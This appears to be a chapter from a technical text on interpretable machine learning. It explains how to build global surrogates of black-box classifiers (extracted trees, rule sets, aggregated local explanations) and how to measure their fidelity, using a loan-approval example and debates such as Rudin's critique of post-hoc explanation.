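An auditor looking for the lender's age rule needs an explanation of the whole classifier, and there are two ways to build one. The direct way is to fit a surrogate to the black box's outputs over the full range of inputs. The other is to collect many local explanations and then select from them, average them or merge them. Some of the resulting summaries only describe tendencies, but others predict the decision on a new application, so an auditor can apply the surrogate test to them.

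### Extracting a decision tree

The simplest direct method takes a few lines of code. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, gives an example. The user trains a neural network, replaces the true labels in the training data with the network's outputs, and fits a decision tree at most three questions deep to the relabeled data. A tree of that depth is enough to match the loan classifier.

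Each question in a decision tree divides the examples, so in larger trees the questions near the bottom are based on very few of them. An outsider with only 100 loan decisions would have about five young debtors from whom to infer the age rule. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which makes up for the shortage by generating new inputs and querying the network about them.

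1. Run the network on every training example and use its outputs as labels. The tree starts as a single end point that gives every input the same class.
2. Choose which end point to expand. TREPAN scores each one by reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity covers those inputs alone. In the loan example, after a first question about income, 60 per cent of applicants reach the stable-income branch, and approving them all is wrong for 50 of the 600. The score is 0.6 × 50/600, or 0.05. The other branch scores 0, because the classifier refuses everyone in it.
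3. Generate extra inputs if fewer than 1,000 examples reach the chosen point. TREPAN draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeping only to the answers that lead to this point, and the network supplies the labels.
4. Choose the question. TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by building an "m-of-n" question, which asks whether at least m of n conditions are true. It adds one condition at a time and either leaves m alone or raises it by one. For applicants with a stable income, it could start from "under 25" and arrive at "at least two of: under 25, high debt", which separates the refusals from the approvals in one question.
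5. Stop expanding a point once the queries show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. A separate limit caps the whole tree at 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on small networks, with at most 40 units in a single hidden layer. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that fits a tree to the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
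|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The question counts understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees, since one m-of-n question can contain several conditions. If each condition is counted separately, TREPAN's promoter trees had 23.8 conditions against 11.2 for C4.5, but its protein-coding trees still had only 36 against 155.

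On promoters, the tree agreed with the true labels more often than it agreed with the network. Because there are only two classes, the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 6 per cent of the examples. These disagreements are errors in the tree's description of the network, even though they would be improvements for a user who wanted a better classifier.

TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can generate inputs whose values rarely occur together. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training inputs, which preserves some correlations between features. Their algorithm samples new inputs from this mixture at each branch and splits on one feature at a time. Its trees were more faithful than those of CART, a standard tree algorithm, on all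 12 combinations of task and black box. For random forests, the margin was tiny on skin-disease data (a fidelity score of 0.970 against 0.967) and larger on prostate-cancer data (0.900 against 0.818).

The extra sampling also made the trees more repeatable. With 20,000 samples per question, pairs of trees extracted from the same diabetes classifier had the same question at 67 per cent of corresponding points, compared with 25 per cent for an older extraction method. Bastani and colleagues proved that, as samples increase, the tree converges on the one the same procedure would build from unlimited data. Even that tree can match the black box poorly if it is too small.

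A black box made of decision trees always has a perfect surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to convert any random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives identical outputs. Even that tree may be too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer also showed that deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

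Language models can now also write surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. It wrote each surrogate as a weighted sum that could include bends and products of two features. The surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's simpler formula. But they had a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's formula had 42. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not read such a surrogate at a glance, though a program can easily test it.

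### Rule sets

Every path through a decision tree begins with the same question, even where that question is irrelevant. Rules can leave out irrelevant conditions. Two rules and a default describe the loan classifier exactly: refuse anyone without a stable income, refuse anyone under 25 with high debt, and approve everyone else. The second rule doesn't need a condition on income because it applies whether or not the applicant's income is stable.

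Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that trees have to grow deep to imitate a complex model. They also argue that long rule sets lack an organising structure, so readers struggle to see which rules share a condition or differ in only one. Their method turns the paths of a tree-based surrogate into rules and arranges the rules in a hierarchy. The user sets limits on the rules' fidelity, coverage, length and level of detail.

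A rule list is harder to use than it looks, because each line applies only if none of the earlier lines did. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students a decision tree and a rule list extracted from the same diabetes classifier. One question about the list required them to see that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65 per cent answered correctly. Although the tree was much larger, 91 per cent answered the corresponding question about it correctly.

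An unordered rule set avoids this difficulty, but to predict every case it needs a convention for inputs to which no rule applies and another for settling conflicts between rules. Without these conventions, two people could read the same rules and make different predictions.

### Choosing representative cases

Someone who will read only a few local explanations needs a good selection. *Why Should I Trust You?* proposes SP-LIME ("submodular pick" LIME), which selects them from a large set of LIME explanations.

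Let W(i, j) be the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of input i. SP-LIME gives each feature the importance I(j) = √(Σ W(i, j)), summed over all the inputs, so features that explain many decisions score highly. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. SP-LIME builds its set by repeatedly adding the explanation that raises coverage most, until the set has as many explanations as the user is willing to read. Finding the best set of that size is NP-hard, but this method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best coverage.

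The loan classifier shows a weakness of this measure. Suppose that each local explanation gives a feature a weight of size 1 if changing it alone would reverse the decision, and 0 otherwise. SP-LIME first picks an applicant aged 25 or over with a stable income and high debt, whose approval depends on both income and age. The next pick must add debt. It could be a young applicant with a stable income and high debt, who is refused, or one with a stable income and low debt, who is approved. If SP-LIME picks the second applicant, its two explanations cover all three features but include no refusals.

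*Why Should I Trust You?* tested the method on online workers, using two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One relied on accidental clues such as message headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0 per cent on its own test data but only 57.3 per cent on separately collected web pages. The other, trained with many of those clues removed, scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent. The workers saw explanations of six documents and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when SP-LIME had selected the documents than when the documents were selected at random. The experiment is good evidence that selected cases help people notice a fault, but it did not test whether people could predict what either classifier would do.

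### Feature importance and partial dependence

Averaging compresses local explanations further. *NormLime* (2019) scores each feature by a weighted average of the absolute values of its weights across many LIME explanations. This gives a single list of global feature importance scores, which is the same for every input, as *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out. Producing the list can be slow because the explainer has to run on the whole dataset. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) reports that simple sums and averages took ten minutes on a collection of documents in a spam-detection task, and describes a method that found a better set of words in a few seconds.

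For the loan classifier, the average can use the same weights of 1 and 0 as before. Changing debt alone would reverse the decision for 130 applicants: the 50 young debtors with a stable income and the 80 young applicants with a stable income and low debt. Changing age alone would reverse it for 150. The importance of debt is therefore 0.13, and the importance of age is 0.15. The importance of income is between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on how many of the 70 young applicants without a stable income also have high debt.

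The resulting ranking is income, age, debt. It is correct, but it does not say that debt and youth matter only in combination. Nor does it predict any decision until the observer adds a way of turning the scores into one. One natural choice is to give applicants with a stable income the income score, subtract 0.15 if they are under 25 and 0.13 if they have high debt, and approve anyone above a cut-off. Applicants without a stable income start from zero. The importance scores do not supply the cut-off, and the result depends heavily on it:

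| Cut-off | Applicants approved | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everyone with a stable income | 95% |
| 0.7 | Everyone with a stable income except young debtors | 100% |
| 0.85 | Only those with a stable income and low debt who are 25 or over | 82% |

All three rules fit the same ranking, so an auditor who reported a fidelity for the ranking would be reporting the fidelity of a particular cut-off. An auditor who has the classifier's outputs could choose the best cut-off, but that amounts to fitting a new surrogate.

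A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one feature. For feature j and value v, it plots

PD(j, v) = (1/n) Σ b(x with feature j set to v),

where b is the black box and the sum runs over all n inputs. If every loan applicant had low debt, the classifier would approve 600 of them, and if every applicant had high debt, it would approve 470. The plot for debt therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.47. The plot for age rises from 0.45 for under-25s to 0.60 for everyone else. These plots give the direction of each effect, which absolute importance scores leave out, but 0.47 is an approval rate over a thousand applicants and doesn't decide any one of them.

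Plotting two features together would reveal the combination. The average is 0 when everyone is under 25 with high debt, and 0.60 in the other three cases. But the analyst has to know which pair to plot, and a model with 25 features has 300 pairs.

Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in their diabetes classifier. In their tree, several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, led to a prediction of low risk among patients over 50 with high cholesterol. A physician suggested that patients with such diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who might already have recommended ways to lower their risk. None of these features was among the 40 most important in the random forest. Abdominal pain had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk across all patients but −0.098 within the subgroup.

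Liu and Yang found the same limitation when they used partial dependence to check GPT-6 Astra's reports of sudden steps in predicted risk. The check rejected 543 reported steps. Most were present in the average but too small to pass. Another 50 occurred as reported for at least 5 per cent of patients, but did not show clearly enough in the average to pass.

### Merging local rules

Merging local rules keeps their conditions, which are lost when feature importances are averaged. Pedreschi et al. (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed a "local-first" approach, which extracts explanations of single decisions and then combines them. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They point out that a set of rules can be used in place of the black box, while averaged importances cannot because they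 are only numbers.

GLocalX starts with one local rule for each record and treats each rule as a small theory of the classifier.

1. Rank pairs of theories by similarity, which is the number of records that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers.
2. Merge the most similar pair, checking the rules against a batch of records. If two rules cover the same record and agree, a "join" makes them more general by widening the conditions they share and dropping the rest. If they disagree, a "cut" narrows the less faithful rule to reduce the overlap.
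3. Keep the merged theory if it does at least as well on a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. Otherwise try the next pair.
4. When no merge passes, discard the least faithful rules. For prediction, the most accurate applicable rule wins, and inputs that no rule covers get the majority class.

Joining two local rules can remove detail that an auditor wants. For example, two true rules about the loan classifier are "if income is stable and debt is low, approve" and "if income is stable and age is 25 or over, approve". They are similar because 370 of the 550 applicants covered by either rule are covered by both. Joining them drops debt and age, since each appears in only one rule, and leaves "if income is stable, approve". This is wrong for the 50 applicants with stable income who are under 25 and have high debt. The final theory classifies them correctly only if it also keeps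 the rule "if debt is high and age is under 25, refuse", which would take precedence over the joined rule because it is always correct.

Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with trees fitted directly to the black box's outputs, using eight combinations of dataset and black box. Trees limited to a depth of four were more faithful than GLocalX in four cases and less faithful in the other four. They had 24 to 30 rules, while GLocalX had 2 to 26. Trees with no depth limit were more faithful than GLocalX in seven cases, but had 76 to 2,956 rules. The main advantage of merging was therefore that it produced fewer rules.

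Pooling the local rules without merging them worked worse than GLocalX in all eight comparisons. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 1,515 pooled rules had a fidelity of 62.7 per cent, while three merged rules had 75.9 per cent. Local rules can be right about the cases they came from but wrong about others they cover.

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from feature attributions. For each class, the method runs a local explainer on the inputs that the black box puts in that class and records the important features of each. It then finds the sets of features that recur together and draws the smallest box of feature values around the inputs that share each set. If a box also contains inputs from another class, a decision tree divides it. Finally, the method selects a small number of boxes that cover the class and turns each into a rule. With good local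 explanations, debt and youth would recur together among the loan refusals and yield the missing rule.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. On average, CFIRE did better than an equally large set of anchors on 13 of the datasets, though on five of those the difference was within the variation between networks. Without a limit on the number of rules, the anchors method did better than CFIRE on eight datasets, using up to three times as many rules.

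### Keeping a few local models

Local explanations of similar inputs are often nearly interchangeable, so most of them may be unnecessary. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, select a few local models and discard the rest. Their procedure generates several hundred local models, measures each one's error on every input, and then adds models one at a time according to one of three goals:

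- maximum coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one selected model has an error below a set threshold;
- minimum loss, the average error when each input uses its best selected model;
- a balance of the two, which by default gives them equal weight.

The 63 per cent guarantee for SP-LIME also applies here, to the coverage, the reduction in loss or the combined score. In practice the selections were close to the best possible. On many of the 12 datasets, five models matched or beat the full set of 500 on new inputs. The selection took seconds, while GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds on the same task.

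Five linear models are short enough to read, but an observer also needs to know which one to use. For a new input, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the most similar training input and use the model assigned to it. A program can do this easily, but a person would need the training data and a way to measure similarity. In the loan example, two local models are enough. One approves anyone with a stable income and classifies 950 applicants correctly. The other was fitted around a young debtor and classifies the remaining 50 correctly. The instruction to use the second model for young debtors contains the age rule, so an explanation without that instruction is incomplete.

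On census data about income, a single linear model had a lower average error on new inputs than even the full set of local models. However, it met the error threshold for only about 60 per cent of the inputs, fewer than the local models covered.

### Choosing a route

A directly fitted tree or rule set is the better starting point for someone who can query the black box freely and wants to predict its decisions. It takes little computation and gives an answer for every input, and in the GLocalX comparison, shallow trees did not have consistently lower fidelity than merged local rules. If a shallow tree fits badly, the analyst can add splits and measure how much each one improves fidelity.

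Combining local explanations makes more sense when they already exist or when the original data are unavailable. Setzu and colleagues ran GLocalX with only the local rules and an estimate of the feature distribution, and its fidelity fell by at most about three percentage points. Combining local explanations also suits a black box that behaves differently in different regions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away these differences, and suggests blending several local models and flagging the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) likewise presents aggregation as a compromise between a global explainer that loses subtleties and local ones that cannot validate the whole model.

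A developer looking for an unknown fault may learn more from SP-LIME's cases, because a person can recognise a suspicious reason without being able to predict the classifier's decisions. Partial dependence plots can show whether a feature's effect runs in the expected direction, such as the effect of asthma in the pneumonia model.

An auditor who already has a particular group in mind can fit a separate tree to it. The income question is enough for loan applicants aged 25 and over. For those under 25, it reproduces only 150 of the classifier's 200 decisions, and the tree needs a second question, about debt, to reproduce the other 50. Comparing the two trees reveals the age rule.

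## Measuring whether a surrogate predicts the classifier

A tree or rule set extracted from the loan classifier still has to be tested on how well it predicts the lender's decisions. The simplest way is to have a program apply this surrogate to new loan applications. A program follows the rules without error, so the score depends only on the surrogate, the inputs and the measure.

### The procedure

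1. Fix the inputs. The tester decides which population the score should describe, then collects inputs from it along with the classifier's decision on each. The rule "stable income is approved" agrees with the loan classifier on 95 per cent of the 1,000 applicants. On the eight possible combinations of features, counted equally, it agrees on seven, or 87.5 per cent. Poyiadzi and colleagues scored a toy surrogate on an even grid of points across the range of the data, but they do not recommend this in general.

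2. Set the complexity limit before seeing any scores. Without a limit, the tester can usually raise fidelity by allowing a larger surrogate, as with the 128-term formulas for stroke models.

3. Fit the surrogate to the classifier's decisions on one sample. A tester who wants to prune the surrogate or choose among several needs another sample for that.

4. Score the surrogate on a fresh sample. A large tree can give every input in the fitting sample its own end point, and it will then score 100 per cent on that sample even if it predicts new decisions badly.

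5. Compare the score with a trivial baseline, usually a surrogate that always gives the most common class. Always answering "approve" agrees with the loan classifier 55 per cent of the time.

6. Report the uncertainty. If a surrogate agrees with the classifier on a share p of n test cases, the Wilson interval, a standard 95 per cent interval for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

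Suppose the tester scores the income rule on 1,000 new applicants and the rule agrees with the classifier on 950. The interval for the rate of agreement runs from 93.5 to 96.2 per cent. With 95 matches out of 100, it would run from 88.8 to 97.8 per cent. Even if a surrogate matched all 1,000 decisions, the interval would run from 99.6 to 100 per cent, so the surrogate could still be wrong about a rare kind of applicant.

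The interval covers only chance variation in the test sample. A different fitting sample might also have produced a different surrogate. Bootstrapping measures this second kind of variation by refitting the surrogate to many resamples of the data, which takes a lot of computation.

### Agreement, kappa and R-squared

The agreement rate, or fidelity, is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the classifier make the same decision. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even for a poor surrogate when one class is much more common than the other. Among the 600 loan applicants with a stable income, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the classifier 91.7 per cent of the time, although it identifies none of the refusals.

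Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the agreement rate and p_e is the rate to expect if the surrogate handed out the same numbers of approvals and refusals at random. The income rule approves 60 per cent of all applicants and the classifier approves 55 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45, or 0.51, and kappa is 0.44/0.49, or about 0.90. Always answering "approve" has a kappa of 0.

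Kappa can mislead too, because it may favour the surrogate that makes more mistakes. Among the 600 applicants with a stable income, a surrogate that refuses those under 25 finds all 50 refusals but also refuses 80 people whom the classifier approves, so its agreement rate is only 86.7 per cent. Its kappa is 0.49, compared with 0 for a surrogate that approves everyone. An auditor looking for refusals might prefer the age rule, but someone who wants the fewest wrong predictions would do better with the surrogate that approves everyone.

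Kappa also depends on the mix of classes. An agreement rate of 95 per cent gives a kappa of 0.90 for the income rule, but it would give only 0.47 if the classifier and the surrogate each approved 95 per cent of applicants. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

Poyiadzi and colleagues report agreement separately for each of the black box's two classes. Unlike the two measures above, this shows which way the surrogate's errors go. The income rule approves all 550 applicants whom the classifier approves, but refuses only 400 (88.9 per cent) of the 450 whom the classifier refuses, so all its errors are wrong approvals.

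R-squared suits black boxes that output a number, such as a probability or a price. It is

R² = 1 − Σ(b(x) − s(x))² / Σ(b(x) − b̄)²,

where b̄ is the black box's average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always gives the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the income rule's squared errors add up to 50 and the total variation is 247.5, so R² is 0.80. The same rule thus scores 95 per cent, 0.90 or 0.80, depending on the measure.

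R² is a poor guide to whether a surrogate predicts the right class. A surrogate that gave 0.6 to every approved applicant and 0.4 to every refused one would get every decision right with a cut-off of 0.5, but its R² would be only 0.35. When many inputs lie close to the cut-off, a surrogate can also have a high R² and get many decisions wrong. Suppose another classifier gave half its applicants a score of 0.51, a quarter a score of 0 and a quarter a score of 1. A surrogate that gave 0.49 to the first half and copied the other scores would have an R² above 0.99, but it would get half the decisions wrong.

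### Fidelity against complexity

A single score describes one surrogate of one size. Repeating the procedure with different complexity limits gives a curve. For the loan classifier, the limit can be the total number of questions in a decision tree:

| Questions allowed | Best tree | Agreement | Kappa | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve everyone | 55% | 0 | −0.82 |
| 1 | Approve if income is stable | 95% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
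| 2 | No better than one question | 95% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Income, then debt, then age | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The second question does not raise fidelity because debt and youth matter only in combination. Among applicants with a stable income, approvals outnumber refusals by 100 to 50 for those with high debt and by 80 to 50 for those under 25, so a tree that splits on only one of these still matches the classifier most often by approving. An analyst who added one question at a time and stopped when fidelity stopped rising would miss the age rule.

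The three-question tree needs only 1.75 questions per applicant on average. It needs one for the 400 applicants without a stable income, two for the 450 with a stable income and low debt, and three for the other 150.

The curve shows how much fidelity is gained at each level of complexity, but not how much is enough. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave that choice to the user's needs. One user might fix the number of features and look for the most faithful surrogate, while another might fix a minimum fidelity and look for the simplest. One question could be enough for a loan adviser who wants a rule of thumb, but an auditor checking for age discrimination needs the two extra questions.

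A user can also penalise complexity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes fitting readable models by minimising the error rate plus a constant, c, times the model's size. This makes the choice between models explicit, although someone still has to choose c. If size is the number of questions in a loan surrogate, the totals are 0.45 for no questions, 0.05 + c for one and 3c for three. The three-question tree has the lowest total if c is below 0.025, and the income rule does if c is between 0.025 and 0.40.

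### Training a network that a small tree can predict

A surrogate fitted after training cannot change the black box, so if the network's behaviour is complicated, every small tree will fit it badly. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with tree regularisation, the method Barnett defended, which makes the network itself easier for a small tree to predict. It relies on the fact that networks with quite different weights can predict about equally well, so training may be able to find one that is both accurate and simple.

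Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights W to reduce a loss, which measures its errors on the training examples. Tree regularisation minimises

loss(W) + λΩ(W),

where Ω(W) is a penalty for complexity and λ sets its strength. To calculate Ω(W), the method runs the network on a set of reference inputs, turns its outputs into yes-or-no predictions and fits a decision tree that reproduces them. The penalty is the average number of questions an input passes through in that tree. Wu and colleagues preferred this to the total number of questions because it counts the steps a person would take to make a typical prediction. The total could penalise a tree that was short for most inputs and long for a few outliers.

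For the loan classifier, the penalty would be 1.75λ. Dropping the rule about young debtors would reduce it to λ. With a large enough λ, training would therefore remove the rule from the classifier itself, whereas an ordinary surrogate can only leave the rule out of its description of the classifier.

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the total, so the total must change smoothly with the weights. The tree's path length does not, because a tiny change in the weights either leaves the tree unchanged or abruptly changes its shape. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. They trained it on weight settings from earlier in the run, paired with the path lengths of the trees fitted to them. There were too few of these at the start, so they added random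 weight settings and settings from separate runs without the penalty. They also discarded old examples and retrained the estimator as the main network changed.

On a speech task, one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds when it included fitting the trees and training the estimator, compared with 2,116 seconds for a similar network with an ordinary penalty on large weights. The estimator was retrained only once every 25 passes, so the average pass took 2,191 seconds, about 4 per cent longer than for the similar network.

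Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks that process sequential data, such as the hourly measurements of patients with sepsis. They scored accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives their results for predicting whether a sepsis patient would need mechanical ventilation, one of five outcomes that each network predicted. The path length is the total for all five.

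| Model | AUC for ventilation | Total path length |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 100 units, no tree penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| Same network, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| Same network, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| Same network, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| Same network, λ = 8,000 | 0.503 | 13.4 |
| Decision tree fitted to the true outcomes | 0.851 | 76.2 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by about a third without reducing accuracy, and the resulting network was more accurate than an ordinary decision tree and had shorter paths. With a heavy penalty, the network did no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues also found that the tree penalty gave better accuracy at short path lengths than the usual penalties on large weights. However, their results include a plain network with only five units, which had an AUC of 0.880 and a total path length of 45.4, so for this outcome, using a smaller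 network worked at least as well as a way to get a simpler model.

Across all the tasks, they report that the networks agreed with their trees on about 85 to 90 per cent of test examples. Agreement on individual tasks ranged from 81 per cent for death in hospital among sepsis patients to 93 per cent for several other outcomes. They list no majority-class baseline beside these figures. If a network predicted death for only a small share of patients, a surrogate that never predicted death would also agree with it for most patients.

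The trees were still useful to a specialist in sepsis, who found the ventilation tree sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was odd because it gave a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to others who had it. The network could be at fault, but so could the tree, since trees and networks agreed least on this outcome.

### The remaining 10 to 15 per cent

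A tree that agrees with a network 85 to 90 per cent of the time doesn't show what the network does in the other cases. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, an extended version of the work, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) argue that perfect agreement would in a sense be undesirable. They hope the network departs from the tree on examples too difficult for a small tree, where the network's extra flexibility helps.

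The true labels can show whether this happens. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so the share of cases where only the network is right and the share where only the tree is right add up to the disagreement rate. The difference between the two shares is the network's accuracy minus the tree's. In Craven and Shavlik's test on heart disease, the network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the extracted tree, and they disagreed on 5.9 per cent of cases. The network alone was therefore right in 4.3 per cent of cases and the tree alone in 1.6 per cent, which means the network was wrong in more than a quarter of the disagreements.

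This calculation shows which model tends to be right, but not why the network departed from the tree in any particular case. Someone who can run both models can at least find each disagreement and look for a local explanation of it, while someone who has only the tree cannot tell which of its predictions are wrong.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a small tree with 95 per cent fidelity may not exist for a given network. They therefore have experts divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and cardiac intensive care, and train the network so that a separate small tree can predict it in each region. They penalise the average path length in the most complex region. When they penalised the sum over regions instead, training sometimes produced a network that gave every input in one region the same class, which allowed more complexity in the others. If we divide the loan applicants by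 age, the tree for those aged 25 and over uses one question and the tree for younger applicants uses an average of 1.65, so the penalty would be 1.65λ.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The unexplained cases are central to Rudin's argument against using surrogates to justify black boxes in medicine, criminal justice and other high-stakes settings. Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and that any other surrogate is wrong about some inputs. If a surrogate is wrong about 10 per cent of inputs, a user who cannot tell which ones has no good reason to trust the explanation or the black box. Rudin adds that a surrogate may reach the same outputs from different features, and would prefer to call such models "summaries of predictions".

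Rudin instead recommends using a readable model from the start. Rudin argues that the difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes is often insignificant for structured data with meaningful features, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. The main example is the COMPAS score, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists or, less strictly, requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are.

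The argument is convincing for the lender. The three-question tree makes the same decisions as the classifier, so the lender could use the tree openly and lose only secrecy. The income rule is wrong about the 50 young debtors, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

The first half of the dilemma applies less to people who do not control the black box. An auditor who extracts the three-question tree cannot make the lender adopt it, but now knows how the lender decides. A perfect surrogate may also be too large to read, such as the single tree that exactly reproduces a random forest. The black box can also help produce its replacement. Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees outperformed trees fitted to the true labels, so training the network first helped even if the user then discarded it. Rudin accepts that black boxes can be useful during development.

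Most published replies address the second half. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict how the output will change when the input does. They also cite an experiment with chest X-rays, in which radiologists who saw the image regions that had influenced an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the system alone. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments found no benefit or even harm, and do not regard explanations as a complete solution. Their evidence shows that an imperfect explanation can be worth having, which Rudin's argument from the 10 per cent does not rule out, but it does not show that a patient or a defendant should accept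 one.

Another reply is that useful scientific models are often false. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) uses an account of idealisation on which a simplification is acceptable if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan's example is the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles do not interact, although at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that counted deposits from roads only within five kilometres but counted those from farms over much greater distances. This simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

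This standard is more informative than an overall percentage. The income rule leaves out debt and age, which don't affect decisions about applicants aged 25 and over but decide the result for the young debtors. A tester could therefore defend the rule as a summary for older applicants, but not as an explanation of every decision. Sullivan concludes, however, that leading feature attributions and counterfactual explanations often fail this standard.

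*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likens a surrogate's simplification of a black box to a readable model's simplification of the world. Both are imperfect but can be useful to people who know where they go wrong. For anyone contesting a decision, though, the comparison overlooks an important difference. A readable model may be wrong about whether an applicant will repay, but its rules produced the decision, whereas a surrogate can also be wrong about what the classifier decided.

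*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) also points out that researchers have found unfaithful explanations in many models designed to explain themselves. Its example is attention, a component of some neural networks whose weights appear to show which words the network used. This is a good reason to test such models, but the problem does not affect a three-rule list, because its rules are the entire calculation.

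### Fidelity to a model and accuracy about the world

A surrogate that predicts a model's outputs well may still explain little about why the model is good at its task. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studies this in neural networks that predict a number, and defines a network's linearity score as the R² between the network's outputs and those of the best linear surrogate.

As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve y = x sin(x) with some random noise. The network predicted the true values with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was about zero, as it should be for a curve that no straight line fits. The result for medical insurance costs was more surprising:

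| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear surrogate against the network's predictions (the linearity score) | 0.92 |
| Network against true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on true costs, against true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate against true costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour but lost the network's advantage over a simple model, and it was less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the costs. This can happen because the surrogate combines the network's mistakes about costs with its own departures from the network, and these errors add up when they tend to push a prediction in the same direction.

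The loan classifier shows the same problem with classes. Suppose that all 50 young debtors would have defaulted and that the classifier is right about everybody. The one-question income rule still has a fidelity of 95 per cent, but the 5 per cent of cases it misses account for the classifier's entire advantage in accuracy over it. If all 50 would have repaid, those cases are the classifier's only mistakes. Fidelity is the same in both situations, so a tester who has true labels should also report the accuracy of the surrogate, the black box and a simple model trained on the labels.

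Eshbaugh also found that a surrogate's fidelity can stay the same after a distribution shift even though the surrogate goes from being less accurate than the network to being more accurate. The paper's network learned California house prices from districts in the middle 80 per cent of incomes. Its linearity score was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth, which it had not seen in training. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's. The network's error rose from 0.519 in the middle range to 0.927 in the richest tenth, where the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower. The steady fidelity score therefore gave no sign that the network had become less reliable.

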